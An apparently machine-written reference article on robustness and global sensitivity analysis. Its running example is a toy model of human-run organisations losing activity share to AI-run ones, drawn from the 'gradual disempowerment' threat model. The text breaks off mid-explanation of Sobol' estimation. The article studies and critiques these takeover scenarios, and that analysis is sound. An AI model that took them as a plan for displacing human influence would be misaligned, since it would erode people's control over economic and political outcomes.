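# Robustness analysis and knife-edge results in formal models of societal risk

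## What formal models of societal risk claim and how their claims can be fragile

Robustness analysis means deliberately changing a model and checking whether its conclusion still holds. A formal model is a set of equations or rules from which people derive conclusions by proof or simulation. Researchers have built such models of epidemics, wars, financial panics and, more recently, societies that hand more and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Their conclusions all have the form "if these assumptions hold, then this happens". Some conclusions hold under many different assumptions, while others depend on one particular assumption, often one the modeller made to keep the algebra short. Both kinds look equally reliable in a paper.

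A model of how humans might lose influence to AI can't be checked against past cases, as an epidemic model can, because such a loss has never happened. The case for modelling it anyway is that the alternative is an implicit model. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running one, with hidden assumptions and untested consistency. Writing the model down does not make it true, but it lets other people change an assumption and see what happens. It also lets the modeller vary the inputs over wide ranges to find where the conclusion holds and where it fails, which Epstein thinks is impossible with an implicit model. He lists sixteen reasons to model other than prediction, including explanation and bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges. Plate tectonics, one of his examples, explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone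 forecast the next one.

Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, replied that this view gives prediction too small a role in judging explanations and goes against centuries of scientific practice. Their objection has some force here, because nobody has a reason to prefer a model of AI risk with no observable consequences to its rivals. Still, we can use even an untestable model to check whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises and how many of those premises it needs, which is what robustness analysis examines.

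### Equations and simulated actors

An equation-based model tracks totals or averages, such as the number of infected people in a city, and specifies how fast each one changes. An agent-based model simulates many individual actors, called agents, that follow rules and whose interactions produce the social outcome. Agents are often people, but they can also be institutions or microorganisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023).

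The standard example is a model of segregation that James Sakoda and Thomas Schelling developed independently. *Introduction to agent-based modeling* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) describes a version in which 133 blue and 133 orange agents start at random places on a 20-by-20 grid, so that on average roughly half of an agent's neighbours share its colour. An agent moves to a random empty cell if too few of its neighbours share its colour. When agents want at least 60% of their neighbours to share their colour, they end up with about 95.7% on average. Even when they want only 30%, and so accept being outnumbered two to one, they end up with about 74.7%, although the program has no rule that requires segregation.

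Equation-based and agent-based models have different drawbacks. An equation-based model of contagion assumes that everyone within a category is alike and mixes evenly with everyone else. Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, compared such a model with agent-based simulations of the same disease, in which individuals differ and meet through networks. For given inputs, the equations produce a single path, while the simulations produce a range of outcomes, including some runs in which the epidemic never takes off. The extra detail in the simulations takes more computing time, which leaves less room for testing variations, and makes it harder to work out why a result occurred.

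When two models disagree, the cause may be their inputs rather than the type of model, as with the smallpox models that Rahmandad and Sterman review. Kaplan, Craft and Wein used equations for a city of 10 million people and concluded that officials should vaccinate everyone after an attack. Halloran and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals and favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of the infected. The obvious explanation was that the equations assumed people mix evenly. But Kaplan and Wein then put the other team's inputs, such as vaccination rates, population and size of attack, into their own equations and closely reproduced the other team's results. They had an interest in defending their model, but the match is evidence against blaming the equations for the disagreement.

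### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. Disempowerment means a large and lasting loss of people's influence over economic, political and cultural outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents an influential argument that delegation could lead to disempowerment without anyone seizing power, unlike the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes it abruptly.

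Some models of societal risk from AI start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI comes to do that work, this second kind of influence weakens, and the explicit kind weakens as a result. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did.

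Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, and states to feel the same pressure from rival states. The losses then reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on lobbying and shaping opinion. Remedies can also backfire. A state that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income has solved an economic problem, but its citizens now depend on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

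The argument distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Its closest precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives off oil or similar income and is therefore less accountable to its citizens. The precedent is only partial, because oil states still need human police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

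The main claims are argued in words rather than derived from equations, though one illustrative plot shows wages rising and then collapsing before automation is complete. A reader can therefore agree with each step and still not know how strong the competitive pressure has to be, or whether a modest counter-pressure would stop the slide. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Later papers by other researchers, including *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) and *The enrichment paradox* (2026), model delegation with equations.

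According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI or a period of delegation is not enough. A model in which delegation rises to 100% therefore shows that at most the first condition is met.

### A two-type model

The two-type model is an illustration devised for this reference, small enough to work through by hand. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its numbers are round ones. It isolates a single strand of the argument, the competition between organisations that keep people in charge and organisations that do not:

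dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b + kx − g) + m(1 − x)

Here x is the share of activity, between 0 and 1, that human-run organisations carry out, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The growth advantage of AI-run organisations is g, and b is the premium people pay for human control, expressed as extra growth for the organisations that offer it. The parameter k sets how the premium changes with x. If k is positive, the premium is larger where human-run organisations are common, perhaps because customers and suppliers are used to dealing with people. If k is negative, the premium grows as they become rare, as it might for handmade furniture. Finally, m is the rate at which human-run organisations re-enter and take activity back from AI-run ones. The parameters g, b, k and m are all rates per year.

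To derive the first term, suppose human-run activity H grows at the rate b + kx and AI-run activity A at the rate g, plus any growth common to both. The human share is x = H/(H + A). Its derivative with respect to time is x(1 − x) times the difference between the two growth rates, because the common growth cancels out. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when H and A are equal and falls to zero when only one of them is present.

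An equilibrium is a state that the model does not leave by itself once it is there. To find the equilibria, one sets dx/dt to zero and solves for x. In the simplest case, with k = 0 and m = 0, the equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − g)

and the equilibria are x = 0 and x = 1. If g exceeds b, the right-hand side is negative at every share in between, so the human share falls towards zero wherever it starts. If b exceeds g, it rises towards 1. Humans lose everything or keep everything, and the sign of b − g alone decides which.

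The path has an exact solution, in which the odds x/(1 − x) are multiplied by e^((b − g)t) after t years. If humans start with 90% of activity, or odds of 9 to 1, and g is 5% a year and b is 3%, the human share falls to one half after about 110 years and to 10% after about 220. If the two rates are swapped, the share rises instead, reaching 99% after about 120 years.

With g held at 5%, the human share of activity eventually falls to zero if b = 4.99% and rises to 100% if b = 5.01%. Yet after a century, the share in both cases is still within a tenth of a percentage point of 90%, too close for a statistician to tell the two societies apart.

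This stark result comes mostly from the assumptions. Setting k to zero fixes the gap between the two growth rates, so nothing that happens along the way can slow or reverse the decline. Setting m to zero means that no human-run organisation ever comes back. If m is positive, however small, the right-hand side equals m at x = 0 and the share rises again. Total human loss is therefore a knife-edge result, one that holds only when a term is exactly zero. The simple case does support the narrower claim that even a small disadvantage wears down the human share if it never lets up and nothing offsets it.

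That narrower claim is still useful because it corresponds to a sentence in the verbal argument. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will "eventually be displaced" by those who do not. In the two-type model, this is true when g exceeds b and both k and m are zero. To drop the last two conditions, a defender of the sentence would have to show that something else takes their place, while a critic can question whether the conditions hold.

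### Four sources of doubt

Rahmandad and Sterman distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters, uncertainty about its boundary (what it includes), and chance events. Models of slow social change need a fourth category, the scenario, meaning the outside conditions that the modeller supplies and the model does not explain. The four are easy to confuse, and a test that addresses one may not address the others.

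Nobody has measured the model's parameters, g, b, k and m. Even a good estimate of b − g, such as 1% a year plus or minus two percentage points, would leave open whether humans end up with everything or nothing in the simple case. Global sensitivity analysis tests for this by varying all the uncertain inputs together and estimating how much each contributes to the spread in the output.

Structure is the form of the model, meaning its actors, equations and feedbacks. The two-type model has two kinds of organisation and may need a third. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous AI agents. Such a team has no obvious place in x. The model also leaves out ownership, so it counts a company that AI runs for the benefit of human shareholders as a plain loss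 to humans. Other models have different omissions. The project list *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* criticises many existing attempts for assuming that property rights and similar foundations of society will hold, when that is part of the question. Varying g and b cannot reveal structural problems like these. Finding them requires rewriting the model in several defensible forms and comparing the results. The usual starting point for working out what agreement among those results would prove is the account of Richard Levins and Michael Weisberg.

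Scenario doubt is doubt about conditions outside the model's equations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The equivalent assumption in the two-type model is that g stays above b permanently. Regulation, war or a chip shortage could push g below b for a while. In the simple case only the accumulated gap matters, so twenty years at plus 2% undo twenty years at minus 2%. Scenario discovery addresses this doubt by running a model many times under different conditions and searching for simple descriptions of the runs that end badly.

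The equation leaves out chance because it treats activity as a continuous quantity that can shrink forever without reaching zero. Real organisations come in whole numbers, so their number can reach zero when the last one closes. Izquierdo and colleagues list infinite populations among the assumptions modellers make purely for mathematical convenience, and say that nobody can know whether such assumptions are harmless without studying models that lack them.

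Suppose there are 100 organisations, 10 of them human-run. At each step, one organisation is chosen at random to found a copy of itself and one to close, and a human-run organisation is 1% likelier than an AI-run one to be the founder. Population geneticists call this a Moran process. The probability that every organisation ends up human-run is (1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N), where r = 1.01 is the relative advantage, i = 10 the starting number and N = 100 the total, which gives about 15%. In the equation, any human advantage guarantees that humans win, but in this version AI-run organisations take over in about 85% of runs.

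The remedy is to run an agent-based simulation many times with fresh random draws and report the whole spread of outcomes. Population size greatly affects the results. With 10,000 organisations, 1,000 of them human-run, and the same 1% advantage, the human side wins in more than 99.99% of runs. The smooth equation therefore approximates an economy of many thousands of small firms fairly well, but it poorly approximates an industry of a hundred firms or the world's couple of hundred states.

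## Stating the claim and listing the assumptions behind it

A claim can be tested only if it is exact enough to turn out false. "AI competition disempowers humans" is too vague, because two people could agree with it while one expects the end of all human influence and the other expects a temporary decline. A testable version specifies a quantity, a threshold for it, a date, and the conditions under which the claim should hold.

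The quantity a model measures affects what its results mean. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm 2020), a manual for describing simulation models, gives the example of a community's vulnerability to flooding, which could mean drownings, travel delays or damage to property. "Disempowerment" is just as vague. The two-type model has no variable for influence, only x, the share of activity that human-run organisations carry out. A result about x bears on disempowerment only if human influence rises and falls with that share. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that link in words, but it can't be tested within the model.

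### Two exact versions of the message

With x as the quantity, the slogan can become either of two claims about a society in which human-run organisations start with 90% of activity and AI-run organisations have the growth advantage (g is greater than b):

- The zero claim: the human share goes to exactly zero.
- The ten-percent claim: the human share ends below 10%.

Both concern the long run and set no date. To see what they require, take the case k = 0, in which the premium for human control is the same at every share. The equation then factorises:

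dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − (g − b)x)

If m is smaller than g − b, the human share settles at m/(g − b). The zero claim therefore requires m to be exactly zero, while the ten-percent claim requires m to be less than a tenth of g − b. With g at 5% a year and b at 3%, the ten-percent claim holds only if m is below 0.2%, meaning that human-run organisations win back less than 0.2% of AI-run activity each year. If they win back 0.1%, they end with 5% of activity, and if they win back 1%, they end with half. The ten-percent claim is therefore robust to small changes in m, but defending it still requires evidence that re-entry is rare.

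The 10% figure is a round number with no theory behind it. A modeller should choose such a threshold before running the model, because almost any result looks dramatic against a threshold chosen afterwards.

### Kinds of claim and the tests they need

Claims of different kinds can come out of the same model, and they do not all need the same evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example from the two-type model | What tests it |
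|---|---|---|
| Possibility | For some parameter values, the human share goes to zero | One correct run with values that could occur |
| Direction | A larger g lowers the human share | The sign of the effect over all parameter values, then in models of other forms |
| Threshold | The share ends below 10% if m is less than a tenth of g − b | The position of the boundary, and how far other parameters move it |
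| Size | The human share ends at 5% | The spread of results when all uncertain inputs vary together |
| Timing | The share falls below 10% within a century | Different rates, starting shares and outside conditions |

Possibility claims are the easiest to establish. For example, the segregation model showed that mild preferences can be enough to separate two groups, but it gave no evidence about why any actual city is segregated.

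The direction claim in the table holds throughout the two-type model, because a larger g lowers dx/dt at every share between 0 and 1, for any b, k and m. It can fail in a model with a different form. Suppose a richer AI-run economy pays for more human-run alternatives, so m rises with the square of g. Let b be 2%, and let m be 0.1% when g is 5%. Doubling g then raises the final human share from 3.3% to 5%.

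A claim about the long run can hold while the matching claim about timing fails. With g at 5%, b at 3% and no re-entry, human-run organisations' share of activity falls from 90% to 55% in a century and reaches 10% after about 220 years. With re-entry at m = 0.1%, reaching 10% takes about 265 years. For the share to fall from 90% to 10% in a century without re-entry, g would have to exceed b by about 4.4 percentage points a year.

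### Sorting the assumptions

Economists have long argued about whether unrealistic assumptions matter. Milton Friedman defended them, arguing that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. With a negligibility assumption, a theorist asserts that some factor has a negligible effect on what is being studied. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the reasoning while the theorist develops the theory.

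The line "m = 0" in the two-type model could be any of these kinds of assumption. As a negligibility assumption, it means that human-run organisations do re-enter, but too rarely to matter. This assumption is wrong for the zero claim however small m is, but right for the ten-percent claim if m is below a tenth of the gap. As a domain assumption, it restricts the model to industries that humans cannot re-enter, perhaps because the skills have died out. The zero claim is then true, but its defender has to show how much of the economy consists of such industries. As a heuristic assumption, it is a temporary simplification, and the result is provisional until the modeller puts m back.

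Friedman's defence works for a negligibility assumption that really is harmless. It doesn't work for an unrealistic domain assumption, because a theory restricted to conditions that never occur applies to nothing. If a paper states only "we assume m = 0", readers must guess which type is meant, and its defenders can switch types when a critic objects.

Musgrave's division misses cases where two factors are each negligible alone but decisive together. If g − b is again 2% and human-run organisations start with 90% of activity, they end with 5% when m is 0.1% and k is zero, and with nothing when k is 2.2% and m is zero. With both changes at once, their share rises towards 100%. Someone who tested each assumption separately would have judged both harmless to the ten-percent claim.

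Some assumptions drive the mechanism, and others only make the mathematics tractable. In the two-type model, the human share falls because of the lasting gap between g and b, while constant growth rates and infinitely divisible activity are there for convenience. If a modeller replaces one of these conveniences with something more realistic, the result should stay roughly the same. If the result collapses, it depended on what the economist Robert Solow called a crucial assumption. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) define an artefact as a striking result that comes from an assumption the modeller thought irrelevant, and they classify artefacts alongside programming mistakes. The zero claim is an artefact of m = 0 unless somebody defends m = 0 as a fact about the world.

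### Silent choices and the ODD protocol

Modellers can sort only the assumptions they know they have made. In an agent-based model, the programmer may make many choices in the code without noticing. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is a standard format for written descriptions of such models. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out its seven elements: the model's purpose and the real-world patterns it should reproduce; its entities, variables and scales; the order of its processes; its design concepts; its starting state; its input data; and its submodels. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does", because they find that modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind, which is simpler than the one they wrote.

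The manual requires modellers to write down which entities they left out, how long a time step lasts, in what order the agents act, and whether a shared variable changes after each agent's move or only once all have moved. These choices, which might otherwise go unstated, can decide the outcome. For example, if a human-run and an AI-run organisation each copy the other's way of working at the same moment, they swap ways of working at every step, forever. If they take turns, they match after one move, and the first mover's original way of working disappears.

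The length of a time step affects which claims a model can support. In the earlier example of 100 organisations that found copies of themselves and close, a step has no stated length, so the model can support a claim about who wins but not about when they win. Grimm suggests giving even abstract models an approximate scale. In the segregation model, for instance, a step could be the time a family takes to sell one house and buy another.

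A description of the two-type model in this format would be short, but it would show that the model has no owners, workers or governments, and that nobody has named a real-world pattern it should reproduce. So the model can illustrate an argument, but there is no standard for judging whether it is realistic.

Grimm and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the protocol. Descriptions typically take five to ten pages and can exceed 30 or 40 for complex models, so they often end up in supplements that reviewers read less carefully. Many modellers believe, "with good reason" in the paper's words, that only the code shows reliably what a model does. Use of the protocol has grown substantially only in the life sciences. A complete description also doesn't show that the modeller's choices were good, since a modeller can document an absurd assumption perfectly.

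### Justifying the range of a parameter

Once the assumptions are listed, each uncertain number needs a range, which can be justified by data, expert judgement or theoretical limits. For the two-type model, price differences between human and automated services would be evidence about b, and records of firms that reversed automation would be evidence about m. In theory, m cannot be negative, because that would push the human share below zero. It also cannot exceed the fraction of AI-run activity that changes hands each year for any reason, because re-entry is part of that turnover.

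Data from an unrepresentative period can mislead. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, recall the formula banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages. It relied on an estimate of how often mortgages fail together, which analysts had drawn from a short period of rising house prices, when joint failures were rare. Data on delegation from the first years of capable AI could mislead in a similar way.

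Expert judgement depends on who the experts are and what model they have in mind. For Yucca Mountain, the planned American store for radioactive waste, modellers assumed that water seeps down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found an isotope of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which pointed to a rate of about 3 metres a year, roughly 3,000 times the top of the range. The range was wrong because the modellers had treated the rock as uniform, when a model with cracks and faults would have been more realistic. Sampling more carefully within the range would not have revealed the error.

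One safeguard is to bring in outsiders. In slides on sensitivity analysis, Saltelli has participants discuss which inputs may matter and help set their distributions before anyone runs the model. Another safeguard is to grade the evidence behind each number, as the NUSAP system does. It gives every quantity a unit, a spread, an assessment of reliability and a "pedigree", a score for how the number was produced. The pedigree scale for empirical basis runs from large sets of direct measurements down to crude speculation.

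When nothing justifies a particular range of values for an uncertain parameter, choosing an arbitrary one does harm because the results look like evidence. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) criticise a World Health Organization estimate of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa, which came from raising ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, with no basis for the 10%.

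A more honest course is to widen the range to its theoretical limits and see which claims survive. The 2012 paper adopts the econometrician Edward Leamer's standard that the set of assumptions should be "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting set of conclusions "narrow enough to be useful". Suppose that g − b could lie anywhere from 1% to 10% a year and m anywhere from 0 to 1%, with k at zero. The final human share then ranges from 0 to 100%, so no claim about its size survives. The direction claim, that more re-entry means a larger human share, holds across the whole range. If the modeller narrows m to between 0 and 0.1%, the share never ends above 10%, and the ten-percent claim appears robust. Saltelli and colleagues use "garbage in, garbage out" to describe suppressing uncertainty in the inputs to keep the output from becoming indeterminate.

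A modeller without a defensible range can still report the break-even value. For the ten-percent claim, that is m equal to a tenth of g − b. Readers can then judge whether m is actually above or below that value, or decide that they don't know.

### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis ranks a model's inputs with measures such as Sobol' indices, but it considers only the inputs the modeller has listed. Sensitivity auditing, which Saltelli and colleagues proposed for models that feed into policy, also examines how the modeller arrived at that list. An auditor asks who chose the assumptions, whose interests they serve and what the modellers left out.

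Under the paper's seven rules, auditors should watch for models used to impress, look for unstated assumptions, check for artificially narrow uncertainty ranges, find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does, insist on openness, check that the modellers answered the right question, and vary all the assumptions together while focusing on one key output.

A search for assumptions can find ones that the original report left out. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The ministry then asked the national public-health institute to estimate the number of cases on the supposition that the lines cause the disease. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of a total of about 110. De Jong and colleagues later identified 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of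 them missing from the institute's report. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by influence. The most influential was the causal link itself, which the ministry had specified in its question. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest pedigree. The most troublesome were built into figures borrowed from other disciplines, which an ordinary sensitivity analysis of the institute's own model would have taken as given.

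An auditor of the two-type model might start with x, because it measures activity in organisations and so leaves out anyone whose influence comes through voting, family or religion.

Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge some of the dangers of auditing, including that people can use doubt to serve their own interests. Tobacco companies amplified uncertainty about smoking, and the American beryllium industry did the same to resist stricter exposure limits. When US officials proposed new rules for risk assessment in 2006, a critic saw them as an attempt to slow regulation in the name of transparency. A company that disliked a warning about delegation could likewise demand an audit of every number in the model. The paper's partial answer is to concentrate on the assumptions that have both a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the conclusion.

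Audits also make every model look bad. After researchers listed 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, stakeholders largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. They may have been right, but the list would have been long for a good model too. People still have to make a decision after rejecting a model, and without one they fall back on the kind of implicit model that Epstein warned about. Auditors choose what to examine and whom to invite, so they can make framing errors of their own. Saltelli and colleagues argue from cases that don't settle whether audited models lead to better decisions than unaudited ones.

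### The 2020 manifesto

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* turned similar ideas into a manifesto. Its 22 authors published it in *Nature* in June 2020, when epidemic models such as CovidSim were central to politics. They ask modellers and model users to pay attention to five things: the assumptions, the hubris of needless complexity, the framing, the consequences of publishing a number, and the unknowns. They also say experts should admit when no defensible number exists, as the American government epidemiologist Anthony Fauci did when a politician pressed him for one.

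On assumptions, the manifesto advises varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations. When three of its authors did this for estimates of how much farmland the world will irrigate, the estimates spread more than fivefold. On complexity, the manifesto returns to Yucca Mountain, where the risk model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but the time water takes to reach the waste store remained uncertain by three orders of magnitude.

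The university news service UOC (2020) reported some criticism from modellers. Saltelli told the service he had expected more, since many modellers are committed to building bigger models. The advice on complexity is the most open to challenge. Each added parameter brings its own uncertainty, but leaving one out amounts to setting it to a particular value, often zero, with complete confidence. Leaving m out of the two-type model makes it simpler, but also makes it wrong about the end state wherever any re-entry occurs.

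The manifesto uses weather forecasting as its example of models that serve society well, and forecasters earned trust by checking millions of forecasts against what happened. Nobody can check models of a permanent loss of human influence this way. The manifesto's other recommendations still apply to these models, but following them depends on voluntary norms, and Saltelli and colleagues concede that infectious disease modellers have not widely adopted similar guidelines that already exist for their field.

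## Varying the parameters with global sensitivity analysis

When a modeller gives every uncertain input a range, the model produces many answers. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely those answers spread, and sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the spread. A local analysis changes inputs near a single baseline, usually a best guess, while a global analysis varies them all together over their whole ranges.

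The two-type model with k and m set to zero is a convenient test of the methods because its answer is easy to check. The larger of g and b determines which type ends up with all activity.

### One parameter at a time

The most common method is to vary one input, hold the rest at their baselines, and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the baselines are g = 0.15 and b = 0.03 a year, so AI-run organisations win. They still win if g is 70% lower (0.045) or b is 70% higher (0.051). A modeller who ran only these tests would report that the conclusion holds despite a 70% error in either number. But if both errors occur together, b exceeds g and human-run organisations win.

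How much this matters depends on how likely the combination is. If g and b are independent and equally likely to be anywhere within 70% of their baselines, b exceeds g in one combination out of 490. The omission matters more when the baselines are closer. With g at 0.05 and b at 0.03, b exceeds g in about 7% of the combinations within 39% of the baselines, even though changing either number alone within that range still doesn't reverse the conclusion.

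Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, use geometry to show how little of the input space an analysis explores when it moves one input at a time. If three inputs are the sides of a cube with the baseline at its centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about 52% of the cube, and with ten inputs the corresponding ball fills about 0.25%. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls even this a "very generous upper bound", because the tested points occupy only a thin cross inside the ball. A hundred randomly chosen points don't fill a ten-dimensional cube either, but they can fall anywhere in it, including near the corners.

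Varying one input at a time has advantages. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that modellers start from values at which the model is known to run, so it is less likely to crash, and that any change in the output must come from the input they moved. If the model is linear, each input has the same effect everywhere, so the method misses nothing. A modeller can also sweep one input across its full range and plot the result, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) recommends for revealing thresholds. Sweeping g in the two-type model with b fixed at 0.03 shows a sudden jump at g = 0.03, but it does not show that the jump moves when b changes.

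Local tests are better at exposing fragility than at establishing robustness. Economists often fix some parameters of a model at assumed values and estimate the others from data. In *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, Alegre Canton (2026) examined a published model of monetary policy and found that, for some choices of which parameters to fix, errors of a few percent in the fixed values could overturn the qualitative conclusion. For the best choice, errors of similar size had little effect on it. A conclusion that fails this close to the baseline is fragile, but one that survives may still fail further away.

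Varying two inputs at a time would catch the reversal between g and b, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, did this for a simulated tumour with ten uncertain parameters. Testing 11 values of each parameter across all 45 pairs required 5,445 combinations, none of which varied three parameters together. A full grid of 11 values for all ten parameters would need about 26 billion.

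### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap improvement in 1991, which is to take the same single steps from many different starting points. The modeller scales every input to run from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point, and moves each input once, in random order, by a fixed step Δ. Each move gives an "elementary effect":

EE_i = (output after moving input i − output before) / Δ

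One such path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect per input. Repeating it from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs, so 20 paths through ten inputs need 220. For each input, the modeller then calculates the average absolute effect, so that rises and falls do not cancel, and the standard deviation of the effects. A small average suggests the input hardly matters. A large standard deviation means the input's effect depends on where the step begins.

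The re-entry rate m is an example. With k at zero, the human share settles at m/(g − b). Raising m from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts that share by five percentage points if the gap g − b is 2%, but by only one point if the gap is 10%, so m interacts with the gap. In a model that cannot be solved by hand, however, the same pattern could mean that the effect of m is nonlinear, and the Morris statistics do not distinguish nonlinearity from interaction.

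That ambiguity may explain why researchers classify the method differently. Rohr and Nardini describe it as a one-at-a-time method that ignores interactions and can mislead, while Saltelli and colleagues count it as global because its steps are spread over the whole space. It works best as a first pass, to find inputs the modeller can safely fix before using a method that needs more computation.

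### Latin hypercube sampling and rank correlation

With a simple random sample, some parts of an input's range may get many points and others none. If a modeller cuts the range into 100 equal slices and draws 100 random values, about 37 slices will be empty on average. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this by drawing exactly one value from each slice. The modeller does the same for every other input and shuffles each input's values before combining them into 100 runs. Each input is then covered evenly on its own, although the combinations may still be uneven.

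This method is usually paired with the partial rank correlation coefficient. To compute it for an input g, the modeller first replaces all input and output values with their ranks. One regression then removes the part of g's ranks that the other inputs can predict, and a second does the same for the output. The coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It runs from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the direction of the effect, so it is useful for checking claims such as "a larger g lowers the human share".

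The coefficient works only if the output keeps rising or keeps falling as the input grows. In the variant in which a richer AI-run economy pays for more human re-entry, with m rising as the square of g and b at 2%, the human share ends at 5% when g is 2.5%, at 3.2% when g is 4%, and at 5% again when g is 10%. If the falling and rising stretches balanced out over the sampled range, the coefficient would be close to zero even though g matters. A scatterplot of the output against each input is a quick way to check for this.

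### Sobol' indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to split the variance of an output, its average squared distance from the mean, into parts belonging to single inputs and to combinations of them. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for the method, write the decomposition for an output Y with k independent inputs as

V(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k

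where V_i is the variance due to input i alone and V_ij is the extra variance due to inputs i and j acting together. Dividing V_i by the total gives the first-order index:

S_i = V(E[Y | X_i]) / V(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when input i has a given value and all the others vary. If that average changes a lot with X_i, the index is large. The index equals the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X_i.

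A model with ten inputs has 1,023 terms in this decomposition, too many to estimate one by one. The total-effect index gathers every term that involves input i:

T_i = E(V[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / V(Y)

The total-order index T_i is based on the output variance that remains when every input except X_i is fixed, averaged over the values the other inputs could take. If T_i is zero, the modeller can fix X_i anywhere in its range without changing the output. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify this, because X_i could still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

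#### A worked example

Suppose g and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2, and let Y be 1 if g exceeds b and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, Y equals 1 with probability 1/2. An output that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so V(Y) = 1/4.

For the first-order index of g, hold g at some value and write u = g/0.2, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. Then Y is 1 whenever b falls below g, which has probability u. The average output is therefore u, and the variance of a uniform variable between 0 and 1 is 1/12:

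S_g = (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3

For the total-effect index of g, hold b fixed instead and write v = b/0.2. Now Y is 1 with probability 1 − v, so its variance is v(1 − v). The average of v(1 − v) over all values of v is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6:

T_g = (1/6) / (1/4) = 2/3

The same steps give b a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-effect index of 2/3. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the interaction between g and b accounts for the remaining third of the variance. The total-effect indices add up to 4/3 because each includes that interaction.

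Because of this gap, measuring one parameter perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty in place. If g is 0.19, b is lower with 95% probability, but if g is 0.10, the probability is only 50%. On average, two-thirds of the variance remains after learning g. Research on the productivity of AI-run organisations could therefore leave the forecast almost as uncertain as before, unless someone also measured how much people will pay for human control.

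The interaction comes as much from the choice of output as from the model. If the output is the gap g − b between the two rates, each input has a first-order index of 1/2 and a total-effect index of 1/2, so there is no interaction. If the output is the sign of the gap, which determines who wins, each input's effect depends on the value of the other. A modeller should therefore choose the output that corresponds to the claim before calculating any indices.

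#### Estimating the indices and what it costs

Most models are too complicated for such integrals, so modellers estimate the indices from model runs. Andrea Saltelli's scheme starts with two independent tables, A and B, each with N rows of random input values and one column per input. For each input i, the modeller makes another table by copying A and replacing column i with the matching column from B. Comparing the model's output for a row of A with its output for the same row of the new table shows the effect of changing only input i.

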